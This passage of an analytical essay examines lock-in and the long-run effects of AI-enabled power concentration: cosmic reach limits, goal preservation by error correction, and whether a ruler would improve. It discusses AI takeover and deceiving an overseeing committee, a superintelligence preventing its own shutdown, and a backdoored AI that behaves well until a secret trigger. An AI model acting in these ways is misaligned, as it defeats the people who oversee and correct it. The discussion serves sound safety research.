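Another reply is that many weaker systems could watch the strong one. Armstrong imagines a large committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does. Anyone who says control must fail has to believe that the superintelligence could trick this committee every time, however thorough it was. He concedes that the argument works only for moderately superhuman AI, not for one that could deceive or seduce any group of human-level minds, which is the case that worries Aguirre most. They therefore disagree partly about how far AI will surpass humans before anyone learns to give it goals that last.

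If Aguirre is right, a human who seems to control a superintelligence has influence for a short time at most, and the AI is really in control. To predict the future, we would then need to replace the general's goals in $c$ with the AI's, and his taste for monuments would matter only if the AI had somehow come to share it.

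## How far and for how long one actor's choices could hold

Even if the general's AI does what he wants, or an AI rules in its own right, the controller still has to deal with distance and time. A monument that falls down after a thousand years would do little to shape the long-run future. Filling galaxies with monuments would require machines billions of light years away to keep building them long after anyone at home could check their work.

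### How much of the universe is within reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region it can still reach the *affectable universe*. This region is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so the affectable universe fills about $(16.5/46.4)^3 \approx 0.045$ of its volume, and nobody on Earth could ever affect more than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can see.

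The affectable universe is constantly losing galaxies. In about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to cross from one group of galaxies to the next, and anyone living in our Local Group will be able to reach only the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies. Ord derives these limits from the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy makes the universe's expansion accelerate. He warns that this isn't settled science, and that the limits may not hold if the expansion stops accelerating.

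Spacecraft travel slower than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies than light can. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within range. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers the launch of probes that each carry a 30-gram machine with an AI on board. The machine lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, and starts building whatever its makers wanted.

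| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Bright galaxies in range | Time the launches need the swarm's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

(The fastest launch isn't the most expensive because it assumes antimatter rockets for braking, which are much lighter than fusion rockets.)

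The 30-gram machine is the most speculative part. With a 500-tonne machine, the most energy-intensive launch would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short for someone planning billions of years ahead. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog post by a writer who says he isn't a physicist, is more pessimistic about the voyage. Electronics would have to survive for billions of years, and a speck of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds. He therefore expects to need 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy, compared with the 2 to 40 that Armstrong and Sandberg allow. Even then, he thinks the launches would use only about 0.1 per cent of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. He also estimates that about one galaxy a year passes out of reach, so if the general took a thousand years to decide, he would lose roughly a thousand galaxies out of billions.

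The distances in the table assume that each probe coasts, slowing down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. A controller could reach farther by having each settled galaxy launch new probes. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) models expansion this way, with a frontier that moves outward at a steady average speed. At half the speed of light, the frontier would reach 8.3 billion light years away, about twice as far as a coasting probe, and enclose more than eight times the volume.

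### Orders that nobody can check

Reaching a galaxy isn't the same as governing it. Olson treats the radius of the affectable universe as a budget of distance, $R_{max}$, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years. Let $v$ be the speed of the frontier as a fraction of light speed. A voyage to a colony at distance $R$ uses up $R/v$ of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another $R$. The greatest distance at which the two can exchange $n$ messages, with the colony sending the first, is therefore

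$$R_n = \frac{v R_{max}}{1 + nv}$$

and the share of the final volume that lies within this distance is $1/(1+nv)^3$.

If the frontier moves at 90 per cent of light speed, colonies in only about 15 per cent of the settled volume can ever report home, and those in only about 5 per cent can also get a reply. At any speed above about 26 per cent of light speed, colonies in most of the volume can't report home, and the share of the volume cut off in this way approaches seven eighths near light speed. Closer colonies could stay in contact for longer. A colony in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 messages with us before cosmic expansion cut it off, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster about 70.

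The general could still send orders to many colonies that can't answer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. But the general wouldn't know what those colonies were doing or whether they were still loyal. Colonies inside the Milky Way could answer him, though an exchange with the far side would take well over 100,000 years. He would therefore have to delegate nearly everything, and his choices would hold in distant places only if the machines he sent kept his goals without supervision.

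These limits also qualify Bostrom's argument that even an agent who cares only about its home planet has reason to gather resources from far away. Olson points out that nothing beyond $R_1$, not even information, can ever be of use at home. A ruler would gain from building monuments there only if he wanted them to exist even though he could never see them. Olson adds that expansion could continue without any shared purpose if each colony found its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. Settlements might therefore spread across a billion galaxies even if the founder's goals died out within the first few.

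### Other civilisations

The controller may also encounter another civilisation. MacAskill's rough personal guess is that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, or if all life on Earth ended, he guesses there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

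If these estimates are about right, a controller who wanted a universe with nobody in it couldn't get one just by killing everybody on Earth. The chance that our region stayed empty would be below $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25 per cent, if other mammals survived, and about half if nothing did. Both are far below the 0.95 that the definition of a reachable future requires. The controller would have to leave behind machines that keep everyone else out and last as long as any empire would have to.

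Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in 2.57 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed and with a five-billion-year start, the number rises to 388 million. Nobody seems to have come. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper in which David Kipping considers the same puzzle for every galaxy, given that self-replicating machines could fill one in about 650,000 years. The lack of any sign of expanding civilisations suggests that they are rare or late. This is good news for a controller who wants to be left alone, although it doesn't rule out meeting another civilisation in a few billion years.

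### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that one set of goals could govern the future for a very long time. In the paper, a feature of the long-run future, such as who rules, is *locked in* at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

Suppose that on Monday a general might found a dynasty, hand power to an assembly or impose his religion. On Tuesday he gives an army of loyal machines the permanent task of protecting his family's rule. If this makes a dynasty 99 per cent likely, it is locked in from Tuesday, even though he might still be able to cancel the order on Wednesday, because he almost certainly won't. Ord instead defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues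 avoid that definition because it requires deciding who counts as able to change things, which is unclear when somebody has designed the machines not to want to change them.

The probabilities in the definition are roughly the forecasts of an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours but was still unsure about things like the weather. Besides stable regimes, the definition covers human extinction and a scattering of colonists in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. A *global value lock-in* happens when everyone with power holds values from a small subset of those that might have won, and is very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

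Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would make lock-in feasible for a wide variety of goals. By AGI they mean AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument doesn't need superintelligence. They argue that an institution could preserve an exact record of its goals, carry them out faithfully, and, if it was dominant, stop anybody else from disrupting it. Their conclusion is about feasibility, so in the earlier notation it concerns $R$ and provides very little information about $p$.

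### Preserving the goal

Writing lets people pass on their values, but not in much detail. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution with AGI could store an entire mind that understood its founders' wishes, and ask it about cases the founders never imagined. The mind could be a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

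Stored data decays, but copying can make up for this. Suppose that each copy of the general's instructions has a 0.1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. A single copy would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Now suppose he keeps nine copies and compares them at the end of each year, restoring any damaged ones to match the majority. The instructions are lost only if at least five copies go bad in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this is

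$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} (0.001)^k (0.999)^{9-k} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 1.3 failures in 10 trillion years. Three copies would fail about once in 330,000 years, so each extra pair helps enormously. The same trick works for calculations, since several machines can do each step and pass on the most common answer. For a calculation with $w$ operations, the corrected version needs a number proportional to $w \log w$, which is affordable even when $w$ is huge.

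This result depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that a single event, such as a flaw in software they all run, corrupts most of them. Losses are now about eight million times as frequent, and the chance of lasting a million years falls to 37 per cent. Going from nine copies to nine thousand makes almost no difference, because the flaw affects the new ones too. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, shared failures would have to happen no more than once in about 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

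Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware errors occur independently. They recommend keeping copies in many distant places to protect against larger accidents, like earthquakes. But distance doesn't protect against a software flaw or an attacker who knows the design. Cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because some hacks might do worldwide damage only when power is very centralised.

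### Carrying it out

A perfect record of the general's wishes is useless if the AI systems stop acting on it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved AI alignment, but they think anyone who wants lock-in faces a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough for lock-in. A dominant institution can ban rival systems, so its own can be slow and expensive, and its engineers can study them for as long as they like. The AI's values also don't have to match the ruler's exactly, since he might well prefer an AI that mostly shares his views to a long line of human heirs who each change things a little.

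This is less reassuring if the general came to power with a superintelligence, because a superintelligence is much harder to check. He could use it once and then switch it off, but he would have to trust it not to prevent the shutdown.

Values can also drift after training. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it can't stop an AI from changing its values in response to what it learns. An AI's goals may be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, which would make them harder for the institution to protect than goals stored in a separate file. The meaning of a goal can shift too, and the AI's idea of the general's nation might be very different after a million years.

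The remedies Finnveden and colleagues propose rely on software's ability, unlike a person's, to return to an earlier state. In a difficult case, the institution can start the original AI from storage, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a decision. It can also present the evidence to many copies in different orders and check whether they agree. AIs that do routine work can return to a tested state every day. AIs that must research a question for years can work under supervisors who spend much less time on it and so have less chance to drift.

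Majority voting has the same weakness here as it had with stored data. Nine copies of one AI share the same habits of thought, so an argument that converts one may convert them all, and the vote will then approve the change. Finnveden and colleagues have an answer, which is to look for cases where a better-informed copy wants something that a less-informed copy strongly rejects. But the institution then has to decide whether the better-informed copy has learned something or gone wrong. If it is frightened enough of drift, it can keep its machines away from the argument, ban the whole subject, or stop philosophy and technology altogether. (Whether free inquiry would lead different rulers to the same conclusions is a separate question.)

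Stopping all progress could make it impossible for an institution to last ten billion years, even if it is the safest way to last a million. Complex life on Earth has perhaps one or two billion years left before the Sun makes it impossible, and an institution that stops progress too early will never leave the planet.

Tests might also miss one kind of disloyalty. An AI could behave perfectly until it sees a signal that its testers can't produce but that it can easily recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution might have to detect this by reading the AI's internal computations, or supervise the AI whenever such an input appears. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument than of the other two. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, and they know of no credible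 objection to total stability. But they admit they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

### Stopping everyone else

Regimes have usually fallen for reasons that a world ruler with obedient machines could remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years because other countries defeated it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that the deaths of leaders were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its machines would not die of old age or refuse to fire on a crowd.

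Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, from becoming a rival power, and from escaping into space to start again. It would have less reason than past dictatorships to control what people believed, since unhappy subjects couldn't overthrow it. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each human.

An AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year in 2022, roughly seven times world output. This assumes that each watcher runs on eight A100 chips, which together probably do at least as many operations per second as a human brain and rented for about $10 an hour. Over past decades, the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold every ten years, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year. An economy that AI had made many times larger could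 afford this, though perhaps not in the first years of a new regime.

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. One estimate puts the risk that a natural disaster ends or permanently cripples human civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. That is one in a million per year, the same rate as the software flaw above, and would be far too high for a regime meant to last a billion years. But the estimate is for a civilisation of people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mostly by filling the air with dust and killing crops. Machines don't need crops, and with a few years of stored energy they could last until the air cleared.

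Alien civilisations are the exception, since they could already be stronger than ours when we met them. Finnveden and colleagues expect that we won't see any for billions of years, even on assumptions that make aliens common. The outcome of a meeting would depend on whether it is easier to attack or to defend territory in space. A regime that still held its group of galaxies after 150 billion years would be permanently safe from outsiders.

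They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could stagnate. Leaving aside disruption by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They describe the arguments as fairly robust in showing at least a 20 per cent chance that this is feasible.

### From a few years of rule to permanent rule

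MacAskill accepts most of this argument and adds several ways early choices could persist. His first example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. Officials could settle disputes about its meaning by reloading the original AI, as if the US Supreme Court could still consult Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty in the same way, so lock-in doesn't require a single ruler.

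Immortality could also keep a ruler's values in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. That seems too confident, because copies of one person could come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans have partly selfish goals, so each Stalin would want to be in charge, and each would know how the others thought. Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would do little for a ruler without loyal guards.

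Rulers could also design the people who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's. A dictator's subjects might then sincerely love him, and he would not need to watch them. Even in free societies, if moral progress happens partly because new generations re-examine old beliefs, parents who build today's beliefs into their children would end that source of progress.

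People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, perhaps to prove his loyalty. If he also gained a preference for keeping his preferences, he would resist changing that one too. If he were also immortal and in power, the effects of his decision to modify himself could last forever.

The last of these mechanisms could work even if nobody wanted to rule the future. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them first can keep them. The long-run distribution of power would then depend on how people first divided up the stars, whether by first arrival, auction or some agreed rule. Castles and trenches also gave defenders the advantage until new weapons ended it, but MacAskill argues that new weapons stop appearing once technology is mature.

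A ruler doesn't need all of this on the first day. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and so on. The probability that it never loses power is

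$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(1 - \frac{0.1}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.81$$

If the regime's risk of falling stays at 10 per cent in every stage, its chance of surviving twenty stages is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, and it is certain to fall eventually. Even a declining risk may not prevent this. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first stage, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the regime has a 69 per cent chance of surviving twenty stages but is still certain to fall eventually.

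If the first stage lasted 10 years and each later stage lasted twice as long as the one before, twenty stages would add up to about 10 million years. A regime that was certain to fall eventually could still decide how people lived for far longer than humans have existed.

But the 81 per cent is harder to achieve than it looks, because each stage is twice as long as the last. For the risk per stage to halve, the risk per year has to fall to a quarter of its previous level each time. A danger that the ruler can't reduce will eventually break this pattern. For example, suppose that aliens have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of arriving and overthrowing the regime. The chance that this happens is about 0.5 per cent during the twentieth stage, which lasts 5 million years, and more than 99 per cent during the thirtieth, which lasts 5 billion. So the idea works best against dangers that better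 planning can keep reducing, like plots and rebellions.

### Competition and decay

Some people think change will never stop. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, treats lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case that this century could matter more than any other. He thinks technology could remove most of what has destabilized past societies, including ageing, chaos, natural events and new generations. He is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies. Another society can still attack a government that controls its own people well, and he sees no particular reason why better technology would change this.

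Robin Hanson's criticism, made on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, centres on competition. As Karnofsky reports it, Hanson expects rival societies to keep growing until their members have to work almost constantly to survive, a world that nobody would have chosen or could prevent. Karnofsky replies that this world would still be predictable in an important way, because we could foresee that hard-working and aggressive beings would fill most of the galaxy. He distinguishes it from both a future that some government chooses and one that stays open and surprising.

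The competitive pressure Hanson describes seems not to apply to a single controller, who by definition has no rivals. Karnofsky says the first developer of advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in technology within months, which could end competition on Earth. But a controller who expands into space may create new rivals. If the goals of colonies that can't communicate drift apart even slightly, the colonies that drift towards faster growth will settle more of the remaining galaxies, and no central power can reach them all to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues think error correction can prevent this drift, which would leave no differences for competition to select among. They also think colonies that meet again could settle any differences by a procedure agreed in advance. If they are wrong about drift, a controller who stays close to home may keep his goals intact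 for longer than one who spreads out.

Some sceptics also deny that a group could be immortal in any sense that matters. Cultures have always changed without anybody steering them, and no civilisation has had much central control over its values. Institutions also decay, and a world government might decay faster because it would have no competitors to punish it for getting worse. MacAskill concludes from the same lack of competition that such a government would last longer. Both could be right, since a world regime might become steadily less competent and more wasteful over a million years while nobody had the means to replace it. The general's family would still rule, but his plans for the galaxy would fail, so a future could drop out of $R$ without anyone overthrowing the controller. The resets that Finnveden and colleagues describe are meant to prevent this decay, although somebody has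 to keep doing them properly.

Another argument for eventual lock-in relies on the passage of time. Karnofsky observes that an open society has repeated chances to become closed, while even a few years under a government that wants permanence could end its openness for good. If the chance of closing were 1 in 10,000 each year, a society would have less than a 1 per cent chance of staying open for 50,000 years. The argument assumes that this yearly chance doesn't fall towards zero, but an open society could try to lower it by guarding against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society that succeeded would have stabilised at least one thing about itself.

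### How much could be settled this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible values are. In the earlier notation, if $E$ stands for everything that happens by 2100, the claim is roughly that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid E)\big] \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

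Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0, and that the two are equally likely. The variance is then 0.25. Reducing it by a third leaves about 0.17, which is the variance for someone who is 79 per cent sure which outcome will happen. In this example, an observer in 2100 would know much more than we do about how things will end, but would still have about a one in five chance of being wrong.

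The figure is MacAskill's judgement, given without a calculation. He says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen, and it depends heavily on AGI arriving soon and setting off very rapid technological progress. It also covers much more than one actor taking control, since a division of the stars among many countries or a treaty that never expires would count too. We therefore can't infer from it how likely the general is to found a lasting dynasty, or whether he would want to.

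## What the people or systems in control would want

A general who could rule for a million years might spend them tormenting his enemies, or he might get bored within a decade and let everyone live as they liked. The probability that he would choose each course of action is $q(a \mid c)$. Imagining what you would do with a superintelligence yourself is a common but poor way to estimate this, because someone who takes control of the world probably wanted power much more than most people do. Absolute power might also change a person's character. If an AI is in control, its goals will have come from training, not from a human childhood.

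### How selection changes the odds

Suppose that 2 per cent of people would rule with extreme cruelty, and that such a person is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control. The chance that the ruler is one of them is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 10}{0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 0.17$$

So a trait can be rare in the population and fairly common among rulers, even if most rulers don't have it.

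The factor of ten is invented, and the true factor depends on how the ruler came to power. The leader of a coup has to be willing to break the law and betray colleagues. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people who are reluctant to murder or betray anyone are at a considerable disadvantage in an unstable state with weak laws. A company board that gains control because its AI obeys it needs much less ruthlessness. Selection can also favour good traits, since people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative, though this also helps people who only seem trustworthy.

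### Dark traits among people who seek power

Althaus and Baumann define malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the *dark tetrad*. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. People have these traits to different degrees, and the traits tend to occur together. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analytic review of the first three, found substantial correlations among them and somewhat higher levels in men.

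Althaus and Baumann's main evidence about rulers is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler ordered his men to film the hanging of people who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it over and over. These acts did little to keep the men in power, so they look like cruelty for its own sake. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that diagnosing the dead is unreliable. Historians may also look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

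Surveys of living people avoid that problem but have others. *What is malevolence?*, a later review of this research, cites a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues of 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults. The meta-analysis estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at about 4.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). Among managers, executives and some other professional groups, the figure was 12.9 per cent. But when measured with the Psychopathy Checklist, which weights criminal behaviour heavily, prevalence in the general population was only 1.2 per cent.

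Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary just as much. In a sample of 43,093 American adults, 6.2 per cent met the criteria when at least one symptom had to cause problems at work or in their social life, and only 1.0 per cent did when every symptom that counted had to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule makes sense for a clinic, but it excludes the narcissists who function well and feel fine, who are the most likely to end up in positions of power.

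The review also reports a 16-question survey of dark traits, answered by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. About 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked would get two. Some of these people were surely joking, or had one hated person in mind. Still, the answers suggest that a wish to hurt particular enemies is fairly common among people who otherwise live decently.

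There is less evidence about politicians. Maier and colleagues gave a six-question version of the survey to candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5. Students are younger than candidates and differ from them in many other ways, so politics may not explain the whole gap. Experts tend to rate US presidents as more narcissistic than the general public is. In a longitudinal study of 1,526 people, more narcissistic people were slightly more likely to supervise others at work.

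If the psychopathy figures are right, the rise from 4.5 to 12.9 per cent multiplies the odds of psychopathy by about 3.1. Suppose someone has to pass three filters of this strength to gain control of a superintelligence, such as becoming an executive, then the head of an AI company, then the winner of a power struggle. The odds would rise by a factor of about 31, and the chance that the winner is a psychopath would be roughly 59 per cent. This estimate is probably too high, because later filters may select for patience and self-control, which many psychopaths lack, and a filter can't keep selecting for a trait with the same strength once most remaining candidates have it. Even so, a modest effect at each stage could compound into a large one by the end.

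Almost all of these results rely on what people say about themselves, and a clever person who wants power has a good reason to lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people can't fake. We also can't rely on opponents to spot the danger. President Truman, for example, thought Stalin would stand by his agreements.

People with dark traits can also hold genuine ideals. According to *What is malevolence?*, Stalin repeatedly risked his life for communism, and a narcissist may truly believe that only he can save the world and that he has every right to crush anyone who disagrees. The head of an AI project could therefore sincerely want to help humanity and still be a dangerous ruler.

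People also disagree about how much a ruler's personality matters. Althaus and Baumann think ideologies like fascism have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the traits of individuals. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann also list people who rose to power in autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Personality should matter more for a general in control of superintelligent AI than for any of these rulers, because he would have no other generals or party to restrain him.

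### The case that secure power would improve a ruler

Few people have asked whether the general would change after taking over. According to an argument that drew attention in 2026, he would probably become a better person, because past rulers were cruel mostly out of greed, fear or ignorance, and a superintelligence would remove all three.

Greed motivated some past atrocities. King Leopold II of Belgium's agents brutalised the Congolese because he wanted rubber, and the United States drove out Native Americans because it wanted their land. A ruler with self-replicating machines wouldn't need anyone's labour, and he could make every one of his subjects richer than a king by giving up a share of his wealth too small for him to notice. Even selfish people usually care a little about strangers, and that would be enough to motivate him to share this much.

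Fear has also driven a lot of cruelty. A king who lost his throne could expect his enemies to kill him and perhaps torture his family, so he had reason to attack anyone who might become a threat. A general who controlled superintelligent AI wouldn't have that reason, because his machines would protect him.

Dictators have often been ignorant because officials told them what they wanted to hear. A regional party chief in the Soviet Union promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production. To meet the target, the region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled production for years. An honest superintelligence would have told Khrushchev that the plan was impossible. A ruler could order his AI to flatter him, but he would know he had given the order, which would make it harder to fool himself.

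The argument also assumes that people's characters depend heavily on their circumstances and change more over a lifetime than we usually think. Competing for power makes people worse, so never having to compete again should make them better. The general also seems unlikely to hold a grudge for several centuries. He might insist on statues and a yearly festival in his honour, but he could be a great hero as easily as a great villain, and most people would rather be a hero.

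One defender of this view puts the chance that a single ruler would produce a good or very good future at 90 to 99 per cent. The remaining 1 to 10 per cent covers rulers whom no amount of safety or knowledge would improve. The defender admits that these numbers are guesses. The argument is not a case for handing the world to one person if there is a safer option. Much of its appeal comes from the further claim that giving everyone a superintelligence would be unstable.

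The optimistic figure of 10 per cent requires either a weak selection effect or very few people who are beyond improvement. If people with terrible values are ten times as likely as others to gain control, the risk stays below 10 per cent only if they make up less than about 1.1 per cent of the population. If they make up 3 per cent, the risk is 24 per cent. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3 per cent of those who took an online version of the dark-trait survey gave answers that would be concerning in someone with influence over transformative AI. But such answers fall far short of a wish to torture people for ever, so this doesn't refute the estimate.

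### The case that he would stay the same or get worse

Pessimists reply that more power has usually meant worse treatment for those without it. Leopold II ruled fairly well in Belgium, where his subjects had some power to constrain him, and horrifically in the Congo, where they had none. He had the same fears and the same advisers in both places. If the difference in power explains the difference in treatment, an AI-assisted ruler should be even worse, because nobody could constrain him.

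A ruler with superintelligent AI could harm people even if he didn't need their labour. He would lack Leopold II's motive for forcing people in the Congo to collect rubber, but the early United States mostly didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and this didn't protect them. With plenty of resources, he could also create beings he prefers to existing humans. Even if he meant well, he could force his religion on everybody or try to re-engineer human nature, as the Soviet Union hoped to do with the "New Soviet Man".

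It is an even bigger assumption that the general's AI adviser would be honest. Rulers have generally preferred people who agree with them, and governments already object when an AI company restricts what they may do with its models. The general might never allow anyone to build an AI that told him unwelcome truths. If his AI flattered him instead, he could come to see himself as a god and other people as not quite real.

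The dictator also has to want to improve. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and nothing would go wrong for him unless he asked for it. A three-year-old with an AI that granted every wish would never face a difficulty it didn't request, and would never mature unless it asked to. It seems unlikely to grow into the best adult it could have been, and a comfortable dictator might be in a similar position.

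An optimist might say that he has for ever to get round to it. If there is a small chance each year that he asks his AI to help him become wiser, he will almost certainly ask eventually. But each year he might also do something that ends this chance, such as ordering the AI never to question him again or editing doubt out of his own mind. Let $\varepsilon$ be the yearly chance of the first and $\delta$ of the second, both small. The probability that he seeks wisdom before he closes the door is about

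$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent and $\delta$ is 3 per cent, this is 25 per cent, however long he lives. A long life gives him more chances to improve, but also more chances to make improvement impossible. Optimists believe that $\delta$ is low, because tying his own hands would mean giving up freedom, and people rarely want to do that. A religious ruler who regards doubt as a sin might disagree. (What he would conclude if he did reflect carefully is another matter.)

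### What history and experiments can tell us

Both sides can explain much of the historical record, partly because they classify the same events differently. Althaus and Baumann count the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions of Chinese people starved, among the atrocities of a malevolent ruler, while optimists blame it on bad information and foolish plans. Both could be partly right, because a callous ruler has less reason to find out whether people are starving. An honest AI would help such a ruler avoid a famine only if he asked and cared about the answer.

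Hitler's film of the plotters' executions is harder for the optimists to explain. The plotters were already dead, so watching the film brought him no wealth, safety or information. An optimist would have to say either that he was one of the rare people whom security wouldn't improve, or that years of fighting for power had made him cruel and centuries of peace would have undone it. We can't test this, because no ruler has had centuries of peace.

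If a dictator in control of superintelligent AI could make a billion people happy with almost no sacrifice, he could torment a thousand just as easily. Most people do seem to have more goodwill than ill will, which is the comparison optimists tend to make, but people can be loving to those inside their moral circle and merciless to those outside it. A dictator will have made many enemies on his way up, so he could be kind on average and still keep some of them imprisoned forever.

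Experiments on power mostly support pessimism, though they test situations very different from this one. Althaus and Baumann cite two psychological studies to support the claim that power tends to corrupt. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) concluded that the corruption of leaders depends on both their power and their testosterone. Cislak and colleagues (2018) attribute corruption to, roughly, power over other people and not to control over one's own life. That distinction matters because the optimists' argument is mostly about how safe the ruler would feel. Control over his own life might do him no harm, or even some good, but he would also have unlimited power over other people. Experimenters can give volunteers only small, temporary power, and its effects may not carry over to someone who is permanently safe and all-powerful.

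Research on how situations shape behaviour doesn't settle whether absolute power would bring out the best in a ruler. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1963, which Jerry Burger revisited in 2009, are famous evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things in the wrong situation. Optimists rely on a similar idea, that a good situation will make a ruler behave well, but Milgram didn't test whether absolute power is a good situation. Althaus and Baumann also report that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and have a genetic component, and that no established treatment for them exists. Security might well improve an average person, then, but do little for the malevolent people who are more likely to gain power. A superintelligence might find a treatment, but the ruler would have to agree to it.

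### Human and AI controllers

An AI that seized power would want different things from a human who did, though not necessarily worse things. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that AI rule would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note.

Davidson expects the average AI to have better values than the average human, partly because of how each gets its values. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and growing up in society still rewards some of this. Developers can watch an AI constantly during training, sometimes read its reasoning, and try to reward only good behaviour. He thinks the results are already visible in the chat models of early 2025, which he finds kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

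The average AI won't seize power. If bad values make an agent more likely to do so, we should compare only the worse humans with the worse AIs, and the spread of values within each group matters as much as the average. Nobody knows what future AI systems will care about, so we are much more uncertain about their values than about human values, whose variation we roughly know.

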